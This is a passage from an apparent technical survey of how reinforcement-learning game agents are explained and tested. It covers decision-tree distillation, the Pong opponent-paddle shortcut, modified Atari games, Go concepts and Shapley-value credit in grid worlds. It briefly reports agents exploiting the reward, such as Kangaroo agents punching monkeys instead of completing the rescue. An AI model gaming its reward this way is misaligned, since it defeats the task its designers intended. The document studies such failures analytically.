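A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. In the game Skiing, for instance, one SCoBot steers right if the flag on its left is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. One could get such a tree by recording a trained network's play and fitting a tree to its actions, but the tree's first mistake may lead to a state that the network never visited. The recording has no example of what to do there, so further mistakes follow.

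Delfosse and colleagues used VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani and colleagues published in 2018, which avoids this problem by collecting states from the tree's own play. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, use the same routine, which has five steps:

1. The network plays, and the algorithm fits a first tree to the recorded states and actions.
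2. The tree plays, and the algorithm records the states it reaches.
3. The network labels each of these states with the action it would take there.
4. The algorithm adds the labelled states to all the earlier ones and fits a new tree.
5. After several rounds of steps 2 to 4, it tests every tree in the game and keeps the best one.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would be costly. As Kohler and colleagues write it, the weight of a state is the average of its action values minus the lowest of them:

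w(s) = meanₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Suppose the ball is far away and the Q-values of moving up, staying and moving down are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.47. The weight is their average minus the lowest value, or 0.49 − 0.47 = 0.02. When the ball is about to arrive, the Q-values might be 0.6, −0.3 and −0.9, which gives a weight of 0.7. The second state then counts 35 times as much as the first when the algorithm fits the tree. If the network outputs only action probabilities, their logarithms can replace the Q-values.

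In practice the weighting may matter less than this suggests. On their own version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues found that it produced smaller trees that played equally well. Kohler and colleagues found no such benefit on Atari Pong, where weighted and unweighted trees of the same size played about equally well. One reason they suggest is that the weights help only if the network's Q-values are accurate.

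The choice of inputs made a much larger difference. An ordinary tree tests one number at a time, so it needs many tests to express "my paddle is below the ball" from two separate heights. If the difference between the heights is an input, one test is enough. Kohler and colleagues found that even large trees without such differences never came close to the original network's score on Atari games. Removing the relations from SCoBots harmed the tree versions in six of nine games but the neural versions in only one, because a neural network can recompute the relations.

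### What the tree showed

In the Pong state that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the tree chose its action from the vertical distance between the two paddles and appeared largely to ignore the ball. This seemed strange, so they looked more closely at how the opponent moves. The game moves the opponent's paddle up or down toward the ball's height, with a small delay. An agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's will therefore be roughly level with the ball.

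To measure how closely the opponent follows the ball, they let an agent play randomly for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames. The Pearson correlation was 0.996, and the Spearman and Kendall rank correlations were 0.995 and 0.964.

A rough calculation suggests that this is accurate enough to play by. With a correlation of 0.996, predicting the ball's height from the height of the opponent's paddle leaves an error of √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 0.09 standard deviations. The playing area is 156 pixels tall, so if the ball spends equal time at every height, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels and the typical error is about 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so a paddle centred on the predicted height will usually hit the ball.

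The correlation may be lower when a good agent plays, because good agents win points with steep shots that the opponent misses. This probably matters little for the shortcut, since the opponent's paddle would be far from the ball mainly while the ball is moving away from the agent.

The ball also flickers on the screen, and Delfosse and colleagues suggest that agents depend on the opponent's paddle because it is a more reliable signal than the ball. This is plausible for agents that learn from images but less obvious for SCoBots, which get object positions from the game's memory. That memory may still contain the ball's position when the screen does not show it.

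### Hiding the opponent and freezing it

Delfosse and colleagues next tested agents, without retraining them, in a version of Pong called NoEnemy, in which the opponent is invisible but plays as usual. The scores of both the convolutional agents and the SCoBots fell to about the level of random play, and the scores of DQN agents dropped similarly.

This is strong evidence that something about the missing paddle matters, but it has the same weakness as blurring part of a frame, because the agents never trained on a Pong screen without an opponent. The SCoBot's input is even odder, because its tree tests the distance to the opponent and must receive some number for it even when there is no opponent.

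A second version, LazyEnemy, keeps the opponent on the screen but holds it still while the ball moves towards the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Their software, HackAtari, changes a game by overwriting parts of its memory while it runs. In LazyEnemy, it checks the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is approaching the agent, keeps resetting the opponent's height to its previous value. Once the agent returns the ball, the opponent can move again.

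This should make the game easier, because the opponent has to start from wherever it stopped. The table shows the scores Blüml and colleagues reported for six kinds of agent trained only on ordinary Pong. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, with a 95% confidence interval in brackets.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 (17 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −12) |
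| C51 | 5 (4 to 6) | −13 (−15 to −8) |
| PPO | 18 (14 to 19) | −15 (−17 to −13) |
| i-DQN | 19 (19 to 20) | −18 (−19 to −17) |
| MDQN | 20 (18 to 20) | −16 (−18 to −12) |
| IMPALA | 9 (7 to 11) | 6 (1 to 10) |

C51, i-DQN and MDQN are variants of DQN, and IMPALA learns a policy and a value function from many copies of the game at once. Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily.

LazyEnemy is a better test than NoEnemy because every object is present and looks normal. Only the relationship between the opponent and the ball is unusual, as when one of the heater's sensors breaks and the two readings differ. Freezing the opponent does not affect the ball on its way to the agent, so if the agent now misses balls it would have hit, its actions must depend on the opponent's paddle, which satisfies the definition of reliance.

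The scores do not show how the policy uses the opponent's paddle. The policy might follow the opponent instead of the ball, as the tree suggests. It might also combine the two heights, or track the ball but behave erratically when the opponent is somewhere unexpected. All three could produce a score of −15, but an agent that follows the opponent should stop level with the frozen paddle. One could test this by fixing the ball's position, varying the opponent's height, and recording the agent's action probabilities at each height. Moving the ball while the opponent stays fixed would show how much the policy relies on the ball.

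IMPALA's small drop shows that good play in Pong does not require this shortcut, although its score in the ordinary game was also lower than most. Blüml and colleagues conclude from their wider results that changing the network's architecture affects adaptation more than changing the learning algorithm. According to their main text, IMPALA used a more complex network than the others. But according to their appendix, the PPO agents also had an IMPALA-style image encoder, yet PPO's score fell to −15. If the appendix is right, the architecture alone cannot explain the difference in Pong.

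### Whether a tree can speak for another network

The investigation involved three policies: a convolutional network that learned from images, a separate small network that learned from object positions and relations, and a decision tree that learned to imitate the small network. If someone deploys the tree, its tests describe exactly how it chooses actions. The tests are weaker evidence about the small network, and are useful only for forming hypotheses about the convolutional one.

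The tree may depend on different features from the small network, which is easy to overlook because the tree copies the network directly. VIPER fits the tree to states and actions, and as in the example of the two heaters that respond to different sensors, such records cannot show which of two duplicate features is being used. Suppose the small network relied entirely on the ball. Because the opponent is nearly always level with the ball, a tree that tests the opponent's height would reproduce almost all of the network's actions. The fitting algorithm chooses whichever test fits slightly better, and a small difference in noise could determine which one that is.

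Collecting states from the tree's own play does not solve this. It helps when the tree's mistakes lead to new situations, but in Pong the opponent follows the ball however the agent plays, so a tree that used the wrong paddle would rarely reach a state that exposed the error. Adding states from LazyEnemy to the training data would help, because there the network's labels would depend on which object the network uses.

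The tree led to the hypothesis that agents might depend on the opponent, which Delfosse and colleagues then tested on the convolutional network by changing the game. The argument about that network therefore does not require the tree to be a faithful explanation. The results from NoEnemy and LazyEnemy would be equally strong evidence if the idea had come from a lucky guess. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps in the same way, as a source of hypotheses to test, although in this case the tree produced a far more specific hypothesis than the maps did.

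Delfosse and colleagues also argue that their results cast doubt on the faithfulness of importance maps. But the maps did highlight the opponent's paddle, which the agents do rely on. The maps also highlighted the ball, and the tests don't show that the agents ignore it. The mistake was to assume that an agent that responds to the ball and both paddles must use them as a person would. Delfosse and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that the maps are too coarse to show how the policy uses what they highlight, as with the displayed score in Amidar.

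### Removing the opponent from the inputs

To repair the SCoBot, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from its list of objects and trained it again. These are the average scores in ordinary Pong over three training runs:

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Convolutional agent | 16.4 ± 1.5 |
| SCoBot with the opponent | 17.2 ± 1.9 |
| SCoBot without the opponent | 17.5 ± 1.8 |
| Human | 14.6 |
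| Random actions | −20.7 |

The repaired agent does no worse than before in the ordinary game, where it wins by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach. This shows that an agent can beat this opponent without receiving its position. The repaired agent also plays well in NoEnemy, but this result is less informative because it is almost guaranteed. The agent never receives the opponent as input, so hiding the opponent leaves its inputs unchanged.

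Removing the opponent is still a rather crude fix. Whether a shot wins a point depends on whether the opponent can reach it, so the opponent's position is relevant to the task, as Suau and colleagues define relevance. A good human player might look at the opponent to choose where to aim, which the repaired agent cannot do. This does little harm in Pong because the opponent is predictable, but against a more varied opponent the same deletion could remove useful information along with the shortcut.

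Delfosse and colleagues also changed the reward. In Pong, an agent that acts randomly needs about 2,230 steps on average to win a point, so early training offers little guidance. They added a reward for keeping the paddle close to the ball's height, which reduced this to about 820 steps. They report that agents trained this way do not rely on the opponent. This approach keeps the opponent among the inputs, but it requires someone to know in advance which feature the agent should follow.

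INTERPRETER, a method by Kohler and colleagues, makes it possible to repair a policy without retraining it. It imitates a trained network with a tree whose tests can use single features or the difference between two, then converts the tree into a short Python program. Before fitting the trees, it removes features that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong. It fits ten trees for each network, adding 10,000 steps of play each time, which takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the original network in six of eight Atari games, and in Pong 16 nodes were enough to beat it.

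Kohler and colleagues report that experts can edit these programs to correct misaligned behaviour in Atari games. In Pong, for example, an expert could replace the opponent's vertical position with the ball's in the relevant line. The edit does not change the network the program came from, so it fixes the agent only if the program replaces the network. This requires a small program that can play the game, and in Tennis no program of up to 64 nodes matched the network.

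### Making the network itself easier to read

Instead of using a surrogate, which can pick the wrong one of two duplicate features, one can train the network so that its connections can be followed directly. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, do this by assigning each unit a position on a plane and penalizing connections, with larger penalties for connections between more distant units. During training, they also swap the positions of important units when that lowers the total penalty.

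Ignoring distance, the penalty on a connection with weight w is ln(|w| + 1), so two connections of weight 1 have a total penalty of 1.39, while a single connection of weight 2 has a penalty of 1.10. The standard penalty, the sum of absolute weights, is 2 in both cases. The logarithmic penalty therefore favors keeping a few strong connections and dropping the rest.

Soligo and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where the agent receives the coordinates of objects relative to itself. As the penalty increased, the networks separated into modules, with horizontal coordinates feeding horizontal movements and vertical coordinates feeding vertical ones. In a task where the agent had to reach one of two keys, the input that identified the correct key stayed connected to both modules, as it should. They also intervened on the network itself, changing the modules' weights before running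 the policy to check what the modules do.

For duplicate features, this has an advantage over a tree, because one can check whether any connections lead from each feature to the output. But the penalty also changes what the network learns. In a task with moving obstacles, strongly penalised networks relied increasingly on information about the goal rather than the obstacles, and returns fell moderately. The readable network may therefore rely on different features from an ordinary network, so one cannot be certain from its connections which features an ordinary network uses.

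### Simplified games and human players

To find out whether Pong was an isolated case, Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games from HackAtari, which offers more than 224 variations of 33 games. They chose mostly changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, because an agent that fails at a harder game may be failing only because of the added difficulty.

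To check that the changes were easy for people, the researchers recruited participants online for 15 of the games, with at least eight people per game. They report the total as 128 in one place and 134 in another. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers measured their score, and then played a variation for 15 minutes. Scores rose in 13 of the 15 games, by a large amount in 11 of them. Scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation changes the maze.

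Blüml and colleagues measure the change relative to random play. If M is the average score and R the score of random actions, the performance change is:

((M − R in the variation) − (M − R in the original)) / |M − R in the original|

For PPO in Pong, if random play scores −20.7 in both versions, this gives (5.7 − 38.7) / 38.7, or a drop of 85%. IMPALA, the most robust of the deep agents, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. SCoBots lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15.

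The comparison with people is uneven. Participants always played the variation last, so they had more practice by then. They could also keep learning as they played, while the agents could not learn during the test. Beginners also have more room to improve than an agent that is already close to the maximum score. These differences could explain why people improved so much more than the agents, but not why the agents' scores collapsed.

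The collapses themselves have different causes, as some of the scores for PPO and IMPALA suggest:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, all bricks red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Boxing, player red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |

In Breakout, PPO played as well as before when the bricks changed colour but failed almost completely when the paddle and ball did. The network receives greyscale frames, so this suggests that it recognises the paddle and ball partly by their brightness, which does not matter for the task. In Freeway, where the player has to get a chicken across a busy road, the PPO agent often failed to cross even when all the cars were standing still.

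The drop in Kangaroo has a different cause. The player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen and rescue a young kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the way earns a higher return, so agents learn to stay at the bottom and punch. The variation removes the monkeys, which are the agent's main source of points. A score of 0 shows that the agent never learned to make the rescue, but this follows from the reward it trained on and isn't evidence that the policy used a misleading feature to choose its actions. Blüml and colleagues treat the drops in general as evidence of shortcuts, which is too broad a conclusion for cases like this one.

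### How often a policy uses a concept, and how much it matters

Someone reading a policy might judge a concept's importance by how often it appears, for example by counting how many of the tree's decisions in Pong involve the distance to the opponent. Pravetz (2026), in *Prism*, tested how frequency relates to importance in agents that play Go on a 7 × 7 board.

Prism derives its concepts from a trained network instead of starting with named ones. The network internally represents each position as a list of 128 numbers, and Prism sorts the positions into 64 groups with similar lists. Each group counts as one concept. A new policy then learns to choose moves using only the current position's group. To measure a concept's importance, Pravetz replaced the policy's move with a random legal one whenever that concept was active, and played 500 games against GnuGo, a standard Go program. The unaltered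 policy won every game.

| Concept | Share of positions | Win rate with random moves | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% | 48.2 |
| C29 | 6.3% | 90.6% | 9.4 |
| C6 | 4.6% | 92.8% | 7.2 |

The most frequent concept, C47, was active in a third of positions, but disrupting it lowered performance by only 9.4 percentage points. C16 was active less than half as often, yet disrupting it lowered performance by five times as much. Relative to how often each was active, C16 mattered about 11 times more. A policy can spend most of its time in states where the choice of move makes little difference, and VIPER's weights are meant to account for this.

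However, winning on this board may require very little strategy. In another of Pravetz's experiments, a policy that always preferred the same move won 97.2% of its games against GnuGo. The groups also changed considerably when Pravetz repeated the sorting with different random starting points. Agreement between the results was only 0.21, on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means chance, so another run might contain no group that corresponds to C16.

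Pravetz also changed the active concept by hand in 500 positions, trying five alternatives in each, and the chosen move changed 69.4% of the time. The new policy receives only the concept, so its preferences could not depend on anything else, and the figure measures how often two concepts lead to different moves. Pravetz presents this as evidence that the concepts cause the agent's decisions, but it does not show that the original network, which never had to choose from 64 groups, makes decisions the same way.

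## Grid worlds: dividing credit among features with Shapley values

Most of the tests so far change one thing at a time, such as a patch of a frame, an object or a sensor reading, so they can miss features that substitute for each other, as in the either-sensor heater. One remedy is to hide every possible combination of features and credit each feature with its average effect. Lloyd Shapley published the formula for that average in 1953 as a game-theory method for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

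In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), Beechey, Smith and Şimşek worked out what the Shapley value formula means for an agent, using grid worlds small enough to compute everything exactly. They also argued that earlier researchers had misapplied the formula. They extended their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025).

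### The formula and its axioms

A cooperative game consists of a set F of n players and a function v that gives the payoff v(C) for every group C of players. Here the players are state features, and v(C) is some output of the agent when only the features in C are visible. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over all groups C that do not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds when it joins C. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the features in C come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what i adds, over every order in which one could reveal the features. With two features there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

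φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)]

Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a bill, so whichever party joins second turns a losing group into a winning one. Each party comes second in a third of the orders, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/3, despite the difference in seats.

Four axioms single out this formula:

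- Efficiency: the credits add up to v(F) − v(∅), the difference between seeing everything and seeing nothing.
- Linearity: if a payoff is a weighted sum of two others, so are its credits.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- Nullity: a feature that adds nothing to any group gets zero.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues remark that it does. Splitting the total equally among all features satisfies the other three and still gives credit to a feature that contributes nothing. Nullity is the axiom that matters most to someone looking for features a policy ignores. Whether it helps depends on how one defines v, because v sets the payoffs and the axioms only determine how to divide them.

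### Two ways to hide a sensor

A network takes a number for every input, so one cannot leave a feature out. The usual solution is to fill in the hidden features with values from states the agent has visited, and average the output over many such values. Conditional filling-in draws these values only from states that agree with the visible features, while marginal filling-in draws them from all visited states.

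For example, the heater turns on when sensor A reads "cold" and ignores sensor B, which copied A throughout training. Each reading occurred half the time in training. Both sensors now read "cold", so the probability of turning on, which is the output to explain, is 1. With both sensors hidden, it is 0.5 under either method.

Under conditional filling-in, seeing only A gives a probability of 1. Seeing only B also gives 1, because A was cold in every visited state where B was cold. The credits are

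A: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

B: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25

Under marginal filling-in, seeing only A still gives 1. But if only B is visible, the value drawn for A is cold just half the time, so the probability stays at 0.5:

A: ½ (1 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0.5

B: ½ (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0

The first method credits a reading for the information it gives about what the heater will do, and B is as informative as A. The second method credits what the network reads, but to do so it has to feed the network pairs of readings that never occurred, such as A warm and B cold. The two scores for body mass index in Chen and colleagues' health-survey model differed for the same reason.

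Three other heaters would have behaved identically in training, and their credits on a cold day show how much each method can detect:

| Heater is on if | Conditional credit for A and B | Marginal credit for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A is cold | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 |
| B is cold | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0 and 0.5 |
| both are cold | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| either is cold | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

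The values in the conditional column had to be the same for all four heaters, because this method only evaluates the policy in states that occurred, and the heaters agree in those states. Although the method queries the network, it has the same limitation as any statistic of the log.

Marginal filling-in distinguishes the heaters that use one sensor, and it credits both sensors of the "either" heater, which changing one reading at a time misses. It cannot distinguish the "both" heater from the "either" heater (the last two rows). Changing one reading would, because it would turn the "both" heater off and leave the "either" heater on. Shapley values average over such differences, so it is worth changing single readings as well.

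### Actions, returns and predictions

SVERL applies the formula to three outputs, each with its own characteristic function v. All three functions use p(s′ | s_C), the probability that an agent following its policy π is in state s′, given that the visible features have their current values s_C. This is conditional filling-in, with values drawn from the states the agent visits over the long run.

For the agent's behaviour, the characteristic function is the average probability of action a over those states:

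v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) π(a | s′)

Beechey and colleagues prove that this policy is the closest to the original, in mean squared error, of all policies that use only the features in C.

For the outcome, v(C) is the expected return from state s when the agent uses that partly blind policy whenever it is in s and its normal policy in all other states. A feature gets credit here only if hiding it changes the agent's choice in s and the new choice leads to a different expected return.

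For the prediction, v(C) is the average of the agent's own estimate of its return, written V̂:

v(C) = Σ p(s′ | s_C) V̂(s′)

The policy does not change here, however many features are hidden. Only the forecast does.

One of their grid worlds has five squares besides the goal. The agent starts in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability. Square 2 is east of square 1, and a straight path leads north from square 2 through squares 3 and 4 to the goal. The agent receives a reward of −1 for each action, including moves into a wall, which leave it where it is, and +10 for reaching the goal. Under the policy, the agent goes east in square 1 and north everywhere else, so it never visits the fifth square. Since only half of the episodes start in square 1, the agent spends 1/7 of its time there and 2/7 in each of squares 2, 3 and 4.

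The state features are the coordinates x and y. The table explains the agent in square 1. The values in the last column hold if the agent predicts its return accurately.

| Visible features | Probability of East | Return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1/7 | 0 | 7.71 |
| x only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| y only | 1/3 | 4 | 6.67 |
| both | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| **Credit for x** | 0.76 | 4 | −1.19 |
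| **Credit for y** | 0.10 | 2 | −0.52 |

If only x is visible, the agent must be in square 1, because that is the only square it visits in that column. If only y is visible, the agent could be in square 1 or square 2, and square 2 is twice as likely, so the probability of going east is 1/3.

Each wasted move lowers the return by 1. When the agent sees neither coordinate, it goes east one time in seven, so on average it walks into the wall six times before it does, and its return falls from 6 to 0. When it sees only y, it wastes two moves on average and its return is 4.

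x gets eight times as much credit as y for the action, but only twice as much for the return. Revealing y raises the probability of East only slightly, but this avoids four wasted moves. Both credits in the prediction column are negative because square 1 is the furthest from the goal, so learning either coordinate lowers the prediction. Someone who read that column as an explanation of the agent's choice would wrongly conclude that both coordinates count against going east.

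A feature's credit can also be negative for the action itself. In square 2, where the right move is north, y gets −0.10 for the action and −0.17 for the return. Revealing only y, the row, makes square 1 more likely, which makes the wrong move more likely too.

These explanations are local, and averaging them does not give a global one. Beechey and colleagues prove that every feature's credit for an action averages to exactly zero when states are weighted by how often the agent visits them. In the heater example, each sensor gets 0.25 on cold days and −0.25 on warm ones. These credits cancel, but credits for the return need not. For this grid world, the 2023 paper also hides features in every state at once, which gives global credits for the return of 1.43 for x and 0.64 for y.

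### A road sign that the car does not use

In another example, a car drives to its destination by following road signs that show a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the car turns right, although the route to the left is equally short. At the second junction, the sign points left and shows 2 miles.

Direction and distance each have a Shapley value of 0.25 for turning right at the first junction, but 0 for the return, because either turn earns the same. A feature can therefore determine an action without affecting how well the agent does.

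But Beechey and colleagues say that this car follows the directions and does not use the distances. The distance still gets half the credit for the turn, because the two signs differ in both direction and distance, and either is enough to tell which junction the car has reached. The same thing happened with the heater's second sensor. For a car that follows the direction and chooses at random when it cannot see the direction, they calculate 0.5 for the direction and 0 for the distance.

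They give two reasons for preferring conditional filling-in anyway. The first is that a trained network uses every input to some degree, so a credit of exactly zero would be rare outside contrived examples. This is probably true but only weakly supports their case. A developer could still learn from a near-zero credit that the network barely uses a feature, whereas the conditional method can give half the credit to a feature the network doesn't use at all.

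The second, stronger reason is that marginal filling-in can produce states that do not exist, and in their view the policy's response to such states is uninterpretable. How serious this problem is depends on the features. A direction of "right" with a distance of 2 miles never occurred, but it could easily appear on a road sign. It is harder to justify using a chessboard with two white kings. In the 2025 paper, they leave the choice to the user, provided the user understands what each method assumes. Marginal filling-in is better for finding out which features a policy relies on, as long as one also checks how strange the filled-in states are.

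### Whether the earlier uses were wrong

Before SVERL, most researchers who applied Shapley values to agents used SHAP, a Python package that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP uses marginal filling-in. Beechey and colleagues list seven studies that applied it to the action a policy outputs, including work on drones, ship docking and controlling a car's speed. They list three more that applied it to a value function and one that applied it to action probabilities. In the 2023 paper, they call such earlier uses "incorrect or incomplete".

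The charge of incorrectness is strongest for value functions. Their example is a grid two squares wide and three high, with goals along the top row, so that going north is always best. The agent visits the other four squares equally often. The action value of North is 8 in the bottom row and 9 in the middle row. For an agent in the bottom row, revealing y lowers the average value of North from 8.5 to 8, whether or not x is visible. So y gets a credit of −0.5, even though neither coordinate affects what the agent does or earns.

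This calculation is correct. Because x and y are independent in this grid, filling in hidden features from the conditional or the marginal distribution gives the same result. The problem is therefore the choice of output to explain, not how SHAP hides features.

However, Beechey and colleagues go on to claim that explanations of a value function have no relation to an agent's behaviour, which is too strong. The choice of a DQN agent depends on the gaps between its Q-values. By the linearity axiom, one can subtract the credits for one action from those for another to get the credits for the gap. In this grid North beats East by exactly 1 in all four squares, so both coordinates get zero for that gap, as they should. (The gap between North and South still gives y a credit of −0.5, because going south from the middle row loses more ground. Gaps measure how strongly the agent prefers an action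 as well as which action it prefers.)

Another objection is valid when a policy outputs a single discrete action, because averaging over hidden features then means averaging action numbers. If left is 0, stay is 1 and right is 2, a policy that goes left half the time and right half the time would appear to stay put. Explaining action probabilities instead solves this problem. The objection does not apply to an output such as braking force, where an average makes sense.

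A milder criticism is that explaining the policy alone is incomplete. In a third grid world, x gets more credit than y for the best action in one square, but the two get equal credit for the return, because revealing x also makes the worst action more likely. An explanation of the policy alone would not show this, but someone who wants to know which features determine the action doesn't need the return. The 2025 paper is less critical of the earlier methods and presents many of them as special cases of SVERL with marginal filling-in.

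According to Beechey and colleagues, Ke Zhang and colleagues applied SHAP to a value function for emergency control of power grids in 2020 and 2021. The resulting SHAP scores can show which measurements the agent uses to forecast its return, but those may not be the ones it uses to choose actions. For example, a low voltage at one substation might mean that trouble is coming whatever the agent does. The voltage would then get a large credit, even if the agent ignored it when deciding how to respond. An operator who took the scores as reasons for the agent's actions might monitor the wrong measurements.

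Neither SVERL paper reports which measurements the power-grid studies found important or describes any test of them, and Beechey and colleagues did not repeat the analysis. Their criticism is therefore about what such scores mean, and does not show that any particular finding about the grid was false. An engineer could test a finding in simulation by altering one measurement before it reaches the agent and checking whether the action changes.

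### A convincing story for swapped numbers

Exact Shapley values can still be misinterpreted, as happened with Taxi. In this standard grid world, the agent collects a passenger and delivers them to a destination, and loses 10 points for trying to pick someone up in the wrong place. The 2023 paper reported that in one state the taxi's y coordinate contributed much more to the return than its x coordinate. Its explanation was that an agent that saw only x might mistake its location for a pick-up point and try to collect a passenger there, while seeing y as well would prevent this.

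In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues reported that they had accidentally swapped the two coordinates, so their earlier published explanation, though plausible, was for values assigned to the wrong features. In the corrected results, x contributes more to the return than y. They say the earlier explanation was not entirely wrong, but considered only some of the combinations of features that a Shapley value averages over. With four features, there are eight groups that a given feature can join, and it is easy to find groups that support an explanation for either coordinate contributing more.

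Beechey and colleagues were more careful with Minesweeper, which they played on a 4 × 4 board with two hidden mines. The state consists of the 16 squares and has about 175,000 possible values. In one position, a single opened square got far more credit than any other, and it was the only clue that fixed the location of the second mine. But the two unopened squares that hid the mines got negative credit for the return. Beechey and colleagues suspected that seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it, which is disastrous when the square hides a mine. They then computed how much credit each of the two squares got for the agent's choice to open it, and found that both credits were positive, as the hypothesis predicted.

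This check is stronger evidence than the story about the taxi because it could have failed. But it still uses one set of Shapley values to support another, and both sets rely on the same conditional method of filling in missing features.

### The cost of exact values, and networks that estimate them

Each additional feature doubles the number of groups. Two features have 4 groups, the Minesweeper board has 65,536, and 36 features have about 69 billion. For a single Atari frame of 84 × 84 pixels, the number of groups has more than 2,000 digits. Each group also requires averaging over all the states the agent might be in.

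Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the values instead. Their method, FastSVERL, explains an action in two stages:

1. The first network receives a state in which a placeholder replaces some of the features, and learns to predict the policy's action probabilities. It cannot tell apart states that differ only in the hidden features, so the best it can do is predict their average. This average is the characteristic function with conditional filling-in.
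2. The second network receives a complete state and an action, and outputs one credit per feature. It learns to make the credits of any group C add up to v(C) − v(∅), using the first network's estimates of v. A final correction spreads any remaining difference equally over the features, so that the efficiency axiom holds.

Explaining returns requires another network to estimate the return for every combination of state and visible features. After training, the second network produces all the credits for a state in one pass.

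Beechey and Şimşek tested this mainly on versions of Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden code using clues about earlier guesses.

| Version | Features | States | What they could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastermind-222 | 8 | 53 | accuracy for actions, returns and predictions |
| Mastermind-333 | 15 | over 100,000 | accuracy for actions and predictions |
| Mastermind-463 | 36 | at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ | only whether training settles down |

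On the smallest version, the mean squared error against the exact values fell below 0.01 for the networks used to explain returns. This is encouraging, but a mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, which would have obscured the credit of y for going east in the five-square grid world. Errors also accumulate, since the second network learned less accurate credits from the first network's estimates than from exact values.

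A variant avoids this by skipping the first network. To train the second network, it replaces v(C) with the policy's action probability in one randomly chosen state that matches the visible features. These estimates are noisy, but the noise averages out during training. On the smallest version, the variant halved total training time and was as accurate as training with exact values.

On the largest versions, training settled within roughly a million updates, and the number of updates hardly grew from 24 features to 36. Beechey and Şimşek acknowledge that this does not show the credits are accurate, because the second network may have learned to reproduce the first one's mistakes. Instead they present an example from Mastermind-463, where the code has four letters, each A, B or C. After four guesses, the agent's next guess is CCCB. The estimated credit for this guess goes mostly to guesses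 2 to 4, while the first guess gets a neutral score. Beechey and Şimşek find this sensible because guesses 2 to 4 show that the code consists of one B and three Cs, which they say makes the first guess redundant.

The first guess isn't redundant under the rules of the game, because without it the agent would have had to choose between two codes. Guesses 3 and 4 rule out a B in the first two positions, which leaves CCBC and CCCB. The clue for the first guess, AACA, was one correct letter in the correct position. That letter can only be the C in third place, so the code must be CCCB.

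A neutral score for the first guess could be wrong, or it could be right if this agent ignores the clue and simply prefers CCCB. To find out, one could change the clue to one correct letter in the wrong position, which would make CCBC the answer, and see whether the agent changes its guess.

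## Sepsis treatment: a policy said to rely on the previous dose

Researchers can change a number in a patient's record before giving it to a treatment policy, just as they can change a clue in Mastermind, but they can't go back and treat the same patient differently to see whether the policy's choice would have been better. When they train a policy on hospital records, they have to judge it using patients whose treatments were chosen by doctors.

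Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors give intravenous fluids to raise blood pressure and, if that isn't enough, add vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that the right balance between the two is still debated.

### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented a policy that recommends doses of fluid and vasopressors in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital, and summarised each patient's data in four-hour blocks. They then used a clustering algorithm to group similar blocks into 750 states. Each action combined one of five fluid doses with one of five vasopressor doses. The reward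 was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not. They counted how often each action led from one state to another in the records, and used these counts to compute the policy with the highest expected return.

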